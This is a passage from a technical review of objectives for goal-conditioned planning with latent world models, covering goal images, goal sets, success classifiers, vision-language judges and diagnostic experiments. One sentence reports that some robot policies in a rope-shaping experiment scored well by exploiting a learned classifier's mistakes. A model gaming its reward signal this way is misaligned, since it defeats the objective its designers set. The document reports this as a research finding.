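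Supervising only some of the quantities in the success test can lower success. In about half of the stacking trials, the cubes were already in place and only the hand had to move. Supervising the hand raised success by 5.9 points in these trials but lowered it by 8.2 points in trials where a cube had to move. Supervising the cubes had the opposite effect. Because these effects partly cancelled out, overall success changed by only −1.3 points with hand supervision and −0.4 points with cube supervision. Hara and Suzuki recommend supervising every quantity in the success test, which never lowered success significantly in their experiments.

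A more accurate reading does not guarantee better planning, either. With a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder, supervising the hand position halved the error in predicting it, from 1.18 to 0.58 cm, yet success at stacking fell from 29.5% to 24.4%. Since the embedding contained the information, the plain distance could have been the problem. Hara and Suzuki changed the cost to measure distance along the directions from which the linear layer read the hand position, which is close to the probe cost described above. Success still did not return to its original level, and they do not know why. This is limited evidence from one encoder and one task whose success also depends on the cubes, but it counts against expecting a probe cost alone to fix a planner.

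This loss makes the embedding record the hand and the cubes more precisely, but it would not remove a timer. The planner still compares the whole embedding, including whatever the encoder has learned about the timer. At best, the relevant differences between plans become large enough to outweigh the timer's effect. Hara and Suzuki's trials could not test this, since the start and the goal always came from the same recording.

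### Predicting only what differs from the goal

An older method uses the goal image to select features. In *Goal-Aware Prediction* (Nair, Savarese and Finn, 2020), the encoder receives the current image and the goal image together, and the model learns to reconstruct the difference between the goal and each future frame. Anything that already matches the goal image has a difference of zero, so the model does not need to use capacity on it. During training, the last frame of each recorded sequence serves as its goal, so no rewards or labels are needed.

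Nair and colleagues motivate this with a theorem about which errors a planner can afford. Let $c_i$ be the true cost of plan $i$, $\hat c_i$ the predicted cost, and $c_1$ the true cost of the best plan. The planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost. Its choice will be within $\epsilon$ of the best if

$$|\hat c_1 - c_1| < \epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad |\hat c_i - c_i| < (c_i - c_1) - \epsilon$$

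where the second condition applies to every plan that is worse than the best by more than $\epsilon$. The proof is short. The first condition keeps the predicted cost of the best plan below $c_1 + \epsilon$, and the second keeps the predicted cost of every bad plan above it, so the planner never picks a bad one.

Suppose the best plan has a cost of 1 and $\epsilon$ is 2. Without doing damage, the model can be wrong by almost 2 about the best plan, by almost 1 about a plan with a cost of 4, and by almost 7 about a plan with a cost of 10. Among plans other than the best, the harmless error grows as the plan gets worse. Nair and colleagues tested this in a simple navigation task with 100 candidate plans. Adding noise to the predictions for the best plans hurt performance badly, while the same noise on the worst plans made almost no difference.

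The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In this example, a timer mismatch that adds 9 to the cost of every plan violates the first condition but leaves the ranking unchanged. The theorem also assumes the true cost is the right one, so it concerns only errors in predicting that cost. A planner with perfect predictions can still fail if the cost itself includes nuisance features.

The model's errors were distributed as the theorem recommends. It had the highest average error of the models that Nair and colleagues compared over 1,000 random action sequences, but by far the lowest on the ten best sequences. They also tested it with a simulated robot arm on four tasks, pushing one or two blocks and opening or closing a door, with 200 trials each. It improved the success rate by 10 to 20 percentage points on three of these tasks. A version that predicted the difference from the starting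 image, and was not given the goal, was competitive on the door tasks.

Taking the difference between the current frame and the goal image removes anything that is the same in both. The wood textures in Karmann and colleagues' tests would largely disappear, because they stayed fixed throughout each episode. A timer would remain, because its reading almost always differs from the one in the goal image, so this rule treats it as something to model. Nair and colleagues expect the same problem with moving distractors and changing light, and think a person would probably have to indicate which kinds of variation matter to the goal.

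### Who decides what is relevant?

The main objection to this approach is that somebody has to know the relevant features in advance. A user who has to list features, label frames and train a probe for every new task loses much of the convenience of a goal image.

Hara and Suzuki reply that the designer need not choose the quantities, because they are already in the success test. This works for a benchmark, where a program has to decide whether each trial succeeded. Outside a benchmark, the designer has to write that test, which means choosing the quantities. Hara and Suzuki had to do this themselves for two of their five tasks, where they also chose a 2 cm tolerance for the hand. They acknowledge that it is unclear what to supervise when success depends on contact or a firm grasp, and that a real robot would need motion capture or an estimator to obtain object positions.

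With ConfigWM, the user only has to name an object. Whoever builds the training pairs does the rest of the work, since those pairs determine what the name implies. Given "red ball", the encoder drops the other balls because it was trained to handle such queries that way on the TwoRoom part of the dataset, which has about 10 million examples. However, one builder could do this work for many users, which makes it more efficient than training a new probe for each task.

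Dynamics alone cannot distinguish a ball that matters from a clock that doesn't. This is a problem for the most ambitious reply, from Toso and colleagues, that the dynamics are enough to determine which features are relevant. Even a rule that kept only what the agent can influence would drop the clock but keep Mario's animation. It would also drop a traffic light, which the agent cannot influence but may need to obey.

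Knowing which features matter is not always enough, because the method still requires them to have the same values as in the goal image. If the task is to put a cup on any free shelf, the cup's position matters, but a goal image shows it on one particular shelf. A planner that compares positions will aim for that shelf, even when another is closer or the first is full. Removing features from the comparison does not let the user specify several acceptable values for one feature.

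## The view that a goal is a set of states, recognised by a classifier

If the task is to put a cup on a shelf, any free shelf will do. If the task is to get Mario to the flag, the timer can show any number when he arrives. In both cases the goal is a set of states, and a goal image shows only one of them. Some researchers therefore replace the image with a goal set, so that the objective can accept every free shelf. The planner can measure the distance from a state to the set, or it can use a goal classifier, a learned function that estimates the probability that an observation shows success.

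### The distance to the nearest success

Let $G$ be the set of all embeddings that count as success. The natural cost is the squared distance from the predicted embedding to the nearest member of the set:

$$C_G(\hat z_H) = \min_{g \in G} \lVert \hat z_H - g \rVert^2$$

If $G$ has one member, this is the ordinary latent goal cost. Suppose instead that shelves at heights of 40, 80 and 120 cm are free, the embedding is just the cup's height, and a plan ends with the cup at 110 cm. The nearest free shelf is 10 cm away, so the cost is 10² = 100. With a single goal image of the cup on the lowest shelf, the cost would be 70² = 4,900, and the planner would move the cup down past the free shelf at 80 cm to reduce it.

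In the Mario example the set has a simpler shape, because it fixes some directions of the embedding and leaves the others free. Let $P$ be the orthogonal projection onto the fixed directions, which keeps the part of an embedding that lies along them and sets the rest to zero. If the goal embedding $z_g$ supplies the fixed values, then $G$ contains every $g$ with $Pg = Pz_g$. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance to any such $g$ is

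$$\lVert \hat z_H - g \rVert^2 = \lVert P\hat z_H - Pz_g \rVert^2 + \lVert (I-P)(\hat z_H - g) \rVert^2$$

The first term is the same for every member of $G$. The second is zero for the member whose free part equals that of $\hat z_H$, and $G$ must contain such a member because it allows every free value. The minimum is therefore

$$C_G(\hat z_H) = \lVert P\hat z_H - Pz_g \rVert^2$$

This is the feature-based cost $C_\phi$ with $P$ in place of $\phi$. Ignoring the timer is the same objective as accepting every timer reading. Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2021) make the same point in terms of probability in *DisCo RL*, where ignoring a dimension of the state amounts to treating all its values as equally likely in a successful state.

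The result also covers an encoder that mixes features, as long as it mixes them linearly. In the earlier example, position moved the embedding along (1, 0) and the timer moved it along (0.5, 0.87). The goal set is the line through the goal embedding in the timer's direction. A plan that reaches the flag ends on this line whatever the timer shows, and a plan that stops two units short ends at a squared distance of 3 from it. The probe cost was 0 for the first plan and 4 for the second, so the two costs rank the plans in the same order.

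Given the winding paths that Karmann and colleagues measured, the successful states in a real encoder probably form a curved surface. If so, a flat goal set is an approximation that works best near the examples that define it.

### Building a goal set from examples

A user cannot list every successful state but can photograph a few. The simplest way to use the photographs is to encode each one and measure the distance to the nearest:

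$$C_{\min}(\hat z_H) = \min_k \lVert \hat z_H - z_k \rVert^2$$

where $z_1, \dots, z_K$ are the embeddings of the success images. Another way is to look at how the successes differ. A coordinate that has nearly the same value in all of them probably matters, and one that varies widely probably does not. The cost can reflect this by dividing each coordinate's squared error by its variance $\sigma_i^2$ among the successes:

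$$C_{\mathrm{var}}(\hat z_H) = \sum_i \frac{(\hat z_{H,i} - \mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the coordinate's average over the successes.

Suppose the embedding has two coordinates, position and timer, and three success frames have the values (10.5, 2), (9.5, 5) and (10, 8). Their average is (10, 5), and the variance is 0.25 for position and 9 for the timer. Suppose also that plans can differ in length, so they end at different timer readings. The table gives the cost of two plans that reach the flag and one that stops two units short of it.

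| Objective | At the flag, timer 4 | At the flag, timer 11 | Two units short, timer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal image, (10, 8) | 16 | 9 | 4 |
| Nearest of the three images | 1.25 | 9 | 4 |
| Variance-weighted | 0.11 | 4 | 17 |

With one goal image, the planner ranks the plan that stops short above both successful plans. Adding the other two images corrects the ranking for the plan that ends at timer 4, which is close to one of the examples, but not for the plan that ends at timer 11, which is outside their range. Variance weighting ranks both successes above the failure because the timer readings in the examples vary widely, so a further deviation in the timer is penalised only lightly.

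The nearest-image method needs an example close to every combination of nuisance values. Three independent nuisances with ten distinguishable values each give 1,000 combinations. Variance weighting needs only enough examples to show that each nuisance varies.

Nasiriany and colleagues use this idea to train a policy. They fit a Gaussian distribution to examples of success, and the reward is higher in states that are more likely under it:

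$$r(s) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ contains the variances and also shows which coordinates vary together, so it can represent goals that concern a relation between objects. When a robot packs items into a box, the positions of the box and the items may vary a lot from one success to the next, but their positions relative to each other stay almost the same. The inverse of $\Sigma$ therefore puts a large weight on the relative positions and a small weight on the box's location.

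### Why a few examples are not enough by themselves

LeWorldModel's embedding has 192 coordinates, so its covariance matrix has 18,528 distinct entries. The embeddings of three success frames can vary in at most two directions around their average. The estimated variance in the other 190 directions is zero, so the estimated matrix has no inverse.

Estimating one variance per coordinate, as in the Mario example, avoids the missing inverse, but a variance can still be too small because the examples happen to agree. If somebody takes the three photographs within a minute, the coordinate for the room's brightness might be 4.00, 4.01 and 3.99, which gives a variance of 0.0001. A plan whose brightness differs from the average by 0.1 then has a penalty of 100, far more than Mario's penalty for stopping two units short.

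A common fix is to add a constant to every variance. Adding 1 reduces the brightness penalty from 100 to about 0.01. In the Mario example, the objective becomes 3.6 for reaching the flag at timer 11 and 4.1 for stopping short, so the planner still chooses the flag. Adding 2 instead gives 3.3 and 2.6, and the planner stops short again. As the constant grows, the weights become more equal and the objective approaches a plain distance to the average success.

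Nasiriany and colleagues regularise differently, by setting every entry of the inverse covariance matrix to zero if its absolute value is below 0.25. The timer's weight in the example is 1/9, so this rule would remove the timer and leave the projection cost. It would not help with the brightness, whose weight is much too large.

A single Gaussian also works badly when the successes form separate groups. If the photographs show a cup on shelves at 40 and 80 cm, the average height is 60 cm, where there is no shelf. Nasiriany and colleagues therefore also study a mixture of four Gaussians. For more complicated goals, they fit a Gaussian in the latent space of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it.

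*Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions* (Conkey and Hermans, 2020) gives a general way to plan towards a goal represented as a distribution over states. If the planner predicts a single final state $x$, the cost is $-\log p_g(x)$, where $p_g$ is the distribution of goal states. If $p_g$ is Gaussian, the cost is, apart from constants, a distance from the mean weighted by the inverse covariance. If $p_g$ is uniform over a goal set, the cost is constant inside the set and infinite outside it.

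In one experiment, a robot arm with seven joints had to reach for an object on a table. The goal was a mixture of possible hand positions around the object, some of which the arm could not reach. The planner found reachable positions without a separate check. With a single target position, someone has to check that the arm can reach it before planning starts.

### Turning a probability into a cost

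The cost is infinite outside a uniform goal set, so the planner cannot distinguish a plan that narrowly misses the set from one that never leaves the start. A goal classifier can have almost the same problem.

Let $p$ be the classifier's probability that the predicted final state shows success. Two obvious costs are $1 - p$ and $-\log p$. A typical classifier first computes a score $s$ that can be any number and then converts it into a probability:

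$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Scores of −20 and −19 give probabilities of about 0.000000002 and 0.000000006. In the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use, $1 - p$ rounds to exactly 1 for both, so the cross-entropy method cannot rank the two plans. Using $-\log p$ instead gives values of about 20 and 19, which the method can rank.

However, the logarithm helps only if the score rises as the agent gets closer to success, and training a classifier does not require this. A robot that has nearly placed the cup and one that has not yet picked it up both get the label 0, for failure. Differences between their scores may reflect any feature that helped the classifier separate successes from failures. A classifier therefore guides a planner well when at least some sampled plans reach success or come close. When none do, the planner may be choosing among them more or less at random.

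### Learning a goal from five images

A goal classifier normally needs many labelled images of success and failure for each new task. Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, reduced this to five images of success. Five successes alone could not train a classifier, because a network that accepts every image makes no mistakes on them. Xie and colleagues therefore used meta-learning, which prepares a network on many other tasks so that a small update on a few examples turns it into a good classifier for a new one. One round of this preparation works as follows:

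1. Choose a training task and take some of its success images.
2. Starting from shared parameters $\theta$, make a small update that raises the network's predicted probability of success on these images.
3. Test the updated network on other images of the same task, including failures.
4. Change $\theta$ to reduce the errors found in step 3.

In symbols, the update in step 2 is

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \sum_{k} \mathcal{L}\big(1, f(o_k; \theta)\big)$$

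where $f$ is the network, $o_k$ is a success image, $\alpha$ is the size of the update and $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual classification loss. If the update produces a network that accepts everything, the failures in step 3 cause a large loss, so training moves $\theta$ away from such starting points. For a new task, the user supplies five success images and the system runs only step 2.

Xie and colleagues prepared 122 training tasks for a robot that arranges objects, such as having one object to the left of another. Each task had roughly 25 successes and 45 failures, with 5,490 different images in total. The robot's arm was in a random position in every image, and about a third of the images contained irrelevant objects. Because the arm's position never predicted success, the classifier could learn to ignore it. It should likewise ignore a timer if the readings vary at random among both successes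 and failures.

The predicted probabilities were not always accurate, so Xie and colleagues gave a state a reward equal to its predicted probability only if this exceeded a threshold, and zero otherwise. They chose the threshold using separate validation tasks. The rule reduces the influence of false positives, but it also makes the objective flatter, since all plans below the threshold score zero.

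They compared the classifier with pixel distance and with distance in the latent space of an autoencoder. Both distances used the nearest of the five success images, so the comparison also tests the nearest-image method. Two of the three experiments were in simulation:

| Experiment | Pixel distance | Autoencoder distance | Goal classifier | True state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping a rope, median error (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
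| Walking to an object, success rate | 33.0% | 44.0% | 77.8% | – |

The rope experiment had 30 test tasks. The robot succeeded if the rope had the right shape, whatever its colour or position on the table, so each goal set was large. The last column shows what the robot achieved when its reward came from the rope's true position. In the walking experiment, an agent in a three-dimensional game environment had to find the object shown in the five images, and a person judged 45 trials.

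The classifier's advantage is large in both, but some of it comes from having success labels from related tasks. The autoencoder learned from the same training images without those labels. The experiments do not test how well the nearest of five images would work in a more recent latent space, such as DINOv2's.

In the simulated experiments, the robot or agent learned a policy. The remaining experiment used a real robot arm and planned with a predictive model. The model predicted video frames for many action sequences, and the classifier scored the predictions. Over 20 tasks with objects absent from the training images, the robot succeeded substantially more often with the classifier than with either distance. When the goal was a single arrangement, about half of the failures came from the planner or the video predictions, and Xie and colleagues estimate that the planner could have completed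 at least 85% of the tasks with a suitable objective. Together, these figures imply that roughly 30% of the attempts failed.

The most common failure occurred when unfamiliar distractor objects were present, even though the training images contained other distractors. The classifier had learned to ignore the robot's arm, but not every irrelevant object. In the rope experiment, some policies scored well by exploiting the classifier's mistakes. Methods such as VICE address this problem by retraining the classifier as the agent learns.

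An agent can also use a classifier to decide when to stop. Xie and colleagues had a robot complete two arrangements in sequence, switching to the second classifier once the first indicated success. A latent distance is less suitable for this when the timer does not match.

### Three costs in one system

Ebert and colleagues included this classifier in Visual Foresight alongside two objectives based on marked points. All three worked with the same kind of video prediction model, so the system is useful for judging which objective suits which task.

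For a marked point, the model predicts a probability distribution $P_t$ over the point's position in the image at each step. The cost adds up the expected distances to the destination $d_g$:

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{d_t \sim P_t}\big[\lVert d_t - d_g \rVert\big]$$

Unlike a classifier, this objective gives the planner a direction. A plan that moves the object part of the way has a lower cost than one that leaves it in place, even if the destination is too far to reach in $T$ steps.

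The system has to find the marked point again each time it replans. For this, Ebert and colleagues trained a second network to align two images from the same recording, a process called registration. The network aligns the current image with the starting image and, if the user supplies one, with a goal image. The system reads the marked point's position from each alignment and gives more weight to the alignment in which the colours match better at that point.

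Tracking made no difference when the robot had to push objects 15 cm, where all versions succeeded in 83% of trials. When it had to push them 30 cm, the success rate was 20% when the system relied on its own predictions of where the point had gone, 45% with a standard object tracker and 66% with registration.

The goal image has a much smaller role here than in DINO-WM or LeWorldModel. It helps locate one point, so a bystander elsewhere in the image adds nothing to the cost. But the user has to mark the point, and the destination is still a fixed place in the image.

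Ebert and colleagues recommend marked points for moving an object to a precise location, especially in a cluttered scene. They recommend the classifier when many arrangements count as success, such as a cup in front of a plate, wherever the plate is. Taking a few example photographs is more work than clicking two points, but it can define a wider range of goals.

### Predicting success before it happens

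With marked points, distance in the image guides the agent towards the goal. A classifier can also guide the agent, by predicting whether it will succeed later instead of whether it has already succeeded. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) trains such a classifier by a method called recursive classification, which uses examples of success and ordinary recordings of behaviour but no reward function.

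Let $C(s,a)$ be the classifier's output for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The method uses the odds $q = C/(1-C)$, which represent the probability of success in the future, with later successes counting for less. For an ideal classifier, these odds satisfy

$$q(s_t, a_t) = (1-\gamma)\,p(\text{success} \mid s_t) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\big]$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount. The first term covers success now, and the second covers success later.

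If an agent heads straight for the goal and stays there, $q$ is 1 at the goal and $\gamma^d$ when the agent is $d$ steps away. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $q$ is 0.35 at 10 steps and 0.12 at 20, whereas a classifier that recognises only finished tasks should give a probability close to zero at both distances.

The formula cannot serve directly as a training rule, because nobody knows $p(\text{success} \mid s_t)$ for every state. The method replaces it with the examples. Each success example gets the label 1. Each recorded step gets the label

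$$\frac{\gamma w}{1 + \gamma w}$$

where $w$ is the classifier's current estimate of $q$ one step later. If $w$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the label is 0.31, which corresponds to odds of 0.45, or 0.9 times 0.5. States just before a success therefore get high odds first, then the states before those, and so on backwards through the recordings.

This resembles learning a temporal distance, but the target is a set of successful states instead of one exact image. Success may therefore still be reachable after a clock in the scene has passed the time shown in the goal image.

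Eysenbach and colleagues tested a similar case, in which a robot had to reach for an object whose size changed at random between episodes. The robot could not change the size, so it could not recreate any of its example images of success, yet it learned the task from camera images. It must have learned a more general criterion for success than matching one of the examples.

Recursive classification also did better than earlier methods on each of seven manipulation tasks in which the robot received numerical state readings instead of images, with 200 success examples per task. It learned to pick objects from a bin and to hammer a nail, two tasks on which the other methods made no progress. But it struggled on harder tasks of this kind when given images. Its probabilities were also poorly calibrated. A planner that only ranks its candidates can still use them, but a fixed success threshold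 would be unreliable.

All these experiments trained policies, and the odds depend on what the policy will do next. A latent planner could use the odds to score the last embedding of each rollout, which would let a short plan account for what happens beyond its horizon. The planner would then need a policy as well as a world model.

Examples of success also leave an ambiguity that more examples of the same kind would not remove. A state may appear often among them because it is especially successful or because the person who collected them often visits it. Eysenbach and colleagues write the relation as

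$$p(\text{success} \mid s) = \frac{p(s \mid \text{success})}{p(s)}\,p(\text{success})$$

where $p(s)$ is how often the person visits state $s$. The examples reveal only $p(s \mid \text{success})$. The usual solution is to assume that the person visits states as often as the robot does in its recordings.

This assumption can fail even in a simple task. Suppose a person tidies cups onto a high shelf in 80% of the example photographs and onto a low shelf in 20%, and either shelf is acceptable. The robot's recordings show the high shelf 10% of the time and the low shelf 30% of the time. The ratio is 0.8/0.1 = 8 for the high shelf and 0.2/0.3 ≈ 0.67 for the low shelf, so the high shelf appears 12 times as successful, and the robot would prefer it despite finding it harder to reach.

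Eysenbach and colleagues also analyse a version that assumes the least favourable visiting frequencies, which encourages the robot to reach many of the examples, not only the easiest. The same ambiguity affects goal distributions. Conkey and Hermans treat the density of goal states as proportional to a classifier's probability of success, which is correct only if all states are equally common to begin with.

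### Vision-language models as judges

All the classifiers so far learn what success means from labelled images or examples. A vision-language model, which has learned from large amounts of images and text, might instead judge success from a written description of the task. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *From Foresight to Forethought*, combine such a model with a latent world model in a system called FOREWARN. It chooses an action as follows:

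1. A policy that has learned from 100 human demonstrations proposes 100 plans, and the system groups them into six.
2. A world model predicts the next 64 latent states under each of the six.
3. A vision-language model turns each predicted sequence into a short description, such as that the robot grasps the cup by its handle.
4. The same model reads the six descriptions and the task, and picks a plan.

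The vision-language model, a version of Llama 3.2, cannot read the world model's latent states without further training, so Wu and colleagues fine-tuned it on recordings for which people had written descriptions. They then compared how often it and GPT-4o, which they did not fine-tune, described new recordings incorrectly. A person judged whether each description matched what the robot had done.

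| Model and input | Errors, cup | Errors, bag of crisps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, predicted latent states | 13% | 25% | 18% |
| Fine-tuned model, latent states of the real outcome | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Fine-tuned model, planned actions as text | 63% | 64% | 63% |
| GPT-4o, predicted images | 64% | 67% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, real images | 39% | 57% | 48% |

The fine-tuned model made nearly as many mistakes when given the real outcome as when given a prediction, so most of its errors came from describing the outcome, not from the world model. GPT-4o was wrong about half the time even with real images, often because it failed to identify exactly where the gripper touched the object. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might do much better.

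Wu and colleagues then ran the whole system on a real robot arm with three tasks, comparing it with an ordinary success classifier that works on the same predicted latent states. They tested the original tasks, then changed the descriptions. In one task, the robot had to pick up a cup to serve water to a guest, so the handle was the right place to hold it. In the changed version, the handle was covered in oil, so the robot had to grasp the rim.

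| Method | Cup | Bag | Fork | Cup, changed | Bag, changed | Fork, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 30% | 20% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Latent success classifier | 80% | 70% | 70% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| FOREWARN | 80% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 70% | 60% |

On the original tasks, the simple classifier did as well as the vision-language model. This is good evidence that a goal classifier can work directly on predicted embeddings, without images. Wu and colleagues report 20 trials per entry, but their margins of error match what ten trials would give, so differences of 10 points mean little.

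On the changed tasks, the classifier did worse than the policy alone. It never receives the description, so it kept choosing plans that would have succeeded before, such as grasping the oily handle. It scored low because its definition of success was out of date, not because it mispredicted what the robot would do. New labels could correct it, while FOREWARN needed only a new one-sentence description.

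The written descriptions in step 3 seem important for this flexibility. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the vision-language model to name the successful plans directly from the latent states, it matched FOREWARN on the original cup task but succeeded in only 30% to 40% of trials on the changed tasks. They also report only small drops in FOREWARN's performance with objects of other colours and sizes and with a different table cover.

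FOREWARN largely avoids the problem of a flat objective because it chooses among plans from a policy that can already roughly do the task. A vision-language model would be harder to use inside the cross-entropy method. Describing six plans takes 1.3 seconds, so describing the 9,000 candidates in one of LeWorldModel's Push-T plans would take more than half an hour at the same rate. A planner could use a latent objective that is faster to compute for most of the search and use the vision-language model to judge only the last few candidates, but the faster objective would still have to keep at least one good plan among them.

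## Does planning fail because of the encoder, the predictor or the objective?

The four remedies change different parts of the planner, so the right choice depends on which part fails. You can't tell which part failed from a success rate, because a bad encoder, predictor or objective can leave the robot in the wrong place. Search can also fail, since the cross-entropy method (CEM) may never sample a plan that works.

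Researchers separate these causes by replacing one part of the planner and keeping the others, or by executing plans and scoring their real outcomes. Each diagnosis predicts a different result:

| Part at fault | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Encoder | Probes cannot read the task-relevant features, and no cost computed from the embedding plans well |
| Predictor | The cost ranks plans well by their real outcomes but badly by their predicted outcomes |
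| Objective | The cost ranks plans badly even by their real outcomes, although a probe can read the relevant features |
| Search | The cost prefers a known solution to every plan that the search tried |

### Changing only the cost in TwoRoom

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, kept a LeWorldModel encoder and predictor frozen and changed only the planning objective. The model came from Singh's earlier reproduction, *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), in which success on TwoRoom depended heavily on the distance to the goal. The planner reached 47 of 50 goals that were 25 steps away, but only 13 of 50 that were 100 steps away, even when allowed three times as many steps. It planned 25 steps ahead in both cases.

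The predictor remained useful for 75 steps, three times as many as the planner needed. Singh ran it on recorded actions and compared its error with that of assuming that nothing moves. The predictor's error was 9% as large after 25 steps and 19% as large after 75.

Singh then drew the dot at recorded positions, encoded the images and compared 7,140 pairs:

| True distance between positions | Average latent distance |
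|---|---|
| 0–20 units | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

Latent distance to the goal stops rising at about 80 units from the goal and falls beyond about 120. The fall is only about 4%, so the flat stretch may do more harm than the decline. A planner that starts 150 units away gets almost the same cost whichever way it moves. The failures fit this pattern. The planner reached every goal within 60 units but only 6% of those between 100 and 140 units away, and in 26 of its 37 failures it ended further from the goal than it started.

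The encoder preserved the dot's position. A linear probe trained on 350 images predicted it in 150 others with an R² of 0.99 and an average error of 1.7 units.

Singh does not explain why latent distance levels off, but SIGReg may be responsible. It pushes embeddings toward a 192-dimensional standard Gaussian, in which two independent points are typically about $\sqrt{2 \times 192} \approx 19.6$ apart. This is close to the level at which the measured distances stop rising, so embeddings of moderately distant positions may already be about as far apart as two random embeddings. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) reports a similar pattern for LeWorldModel on Push-T, where the median latent distance was 19.7 and the rank correlation between latent and true distance was only 0.16.

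Singh tried two other costs. The decoded-position cost is a probe cost, which compares the dot's positions as the probe reads them. The learned temporal distance is a small network trained on the number of steps between frames of a recording, much like Bai and Xiong's. Singh also tested both costs on the weights that Maes and colleagues had released:

| Model and distance to the goal | Latent distance | Decoded position | Learned temporal distance |
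|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's model, 25 steps | 94% | 92% | 98% |
| Singh's model, 100 steps | 26% | 88% | 98% |
| Original weights, 100 steps | 14% | 70% | 34% |

These comparisons are strong evidence against the latent goal cost for distant goals, because each used the same episodes, model and search settings. On Singh's model, planning with temporal distance solved 37 episodes that planning with latent distance failed, and failed only one that latent distance had solved.

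The gap between 98% and 88% is five episodes out of 50, which could be chance, but the wall is a reason to expect a gap. For positions the same straight-line distance apart, the learned temporal distance was 24% larger when the wall lay between them, while latent distance was 4% smaller. The distance between decoded positions does not account for the wall.

These results do not explain why LeWorldModel did worse than PLDM in the original TwoRoom comparison. That comparison used goals 25 steps away, and the new costs made no clear difference at that distance.

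### Why the order reversed on the original weights

On the original weights, the temporal distance did much worse than the decoded position. Singh traces this to the predictor. The temporal network learned from embeddings of real frames, but during planning it has to score predicted embeddings. With the original predictor, which has a one-step error of 0.410, replacing a real embedding with a predicted one raised the network's average error from 10.4 to 18.0 steps. With Singh's predictor, which has a one-step error of 0.116, the same replacement raised it only from 12.5 to 12.9 steps.

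A nonlinear network can give erratic outputs for inputs unlike its training data. A linear probe is usually more reliable because its output changes only in proportion to the error in the embedding. The simpler objective can therefore work better when the predictor is poor, even though it doesn't account for the wall.

This is probably not the whole explanation. Singh retrained the temporal network on predicted embeddings as well, which reduced its error to 7.4 steps on real embeddings and 8.2 on predicted ones. The 34% in the table comes from this retrained version. The remaining failures may occur because the extra training used predictions for recorded actions, while CEM also tries action sequences that appear in no recording. Singh did not test this. The reversal still shows that the objective was not the only problem with the original model, because the benefit of a better cost function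 depended on the predictor.

The study is limited to one simple environment with two position coordinates and one training seed per model. A single independent author did the study and also produced the reproduction. The recordings have at most 101 frames, so every 100-step test pairs the first frame of a full-length recording with its last.

Singh also compared four trained models. The two whose latent distance tracked true distance well reached 80% and 66% of the distant goals, against 26% and 14% for the other two. But the models also differed in history length, action format and image normalisation, so this comparison cannot show what caused the gap. Singh adds that the more accurately a model predicted, the less often it succeeded. The reported errors don't fully support this, because the original model both predicts less accurately and plans worse than Singh's.

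Other work suggests that the problem also occurs outside TwoRoom. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) replaces the straight-line distance with one that follows a graph through the region where real embeddings lie. Across four tasks, planning with the straight-line distance did worse on physically distant goals, and the new distance helped most on those goals. The ranking adapter of Mylonas and Spyropoulos also improved planning by changing only the objective.

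### A perfect simulator in Meta-World

In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) removed both the encoder and the predictor. Their planner tried each candidate plan in the simulator, so its predictions were perfect. It scored plans by the true distance between the reached and target states, based on the hand's position, the object's position and the gripper's opening. It looked five control steps ahead, with two robot actions per step, and replanned after every step.

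Over 16 Meta-World tasks with 20 episodes each, planning succeeded in 92% of episodes when the target was five steps ahead on an expert's path, and in 41% when it was 20 steps ahead. Every episode that succeeded with the farther target also succeeded with the nearer one, and another 165 succeeded only with the nearer one.

At the same two distances, a planner with learned components succeeded in 76% of episodes for near targets and 40% for distant ones. Perfect prediction was therefore 16 points better for near targets but only one point better for distant ones. The comparison is not exact because the learned planner used cosine distance between embeddings.

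Alrasheed and colleagues attribute the failures to the gap between the end of the rollout and the target. Moving the hand into position for a grasp can be a detour, like the route through the doorway in DotWall, and a rollout that ends partway makes the correct plan look worse. Candidates also become harder to tell apart when the target is further ahead. In their tests with the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder, the best of 100 random candidates scored 40% below the average when the target was five steps ahead, but only 7% below it at 20 steps.

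A predictor 81 times larger did not help the model rank expert actions above random ones for more distant targets. Longer rollouts and nearby subgoals were more effective. These results are for the learned planner on the 16 tasks, with a new observation after every step:

| Target | Rollout | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Final image from the same episode | 5 steps | 30% |
| Final image from the same episode | 30 steps, same computation | 47% |
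| Final image from the same episode | 30 steps, six times the computation | 52% |
| Subgoals five steps ahead | 5 steps | 76% |
| Final image from another reset | 5 steps | 25% |
| Final image from another reset | 30 steps, six times the computation | 32% |

The subgoals came from an expert performing the same episode, so the results show that the planner can use nearby targets but don't show that a user could supply such targets. Planning with subgoals also required a trained predictor. In a related test on four tasks, the success rate with subgoals was 76% with trained predictors and 0.8% with an untrained one.

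Some tasks are too easy to test the predictor. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) reports that a planner closed a door in 28 of 30 attempts with a trained predictor and 27 of 30 with an untrained one. With snow in the images and a different encoder, the planner again succeeded 28 times with the trained predictor but never with the untrained one.

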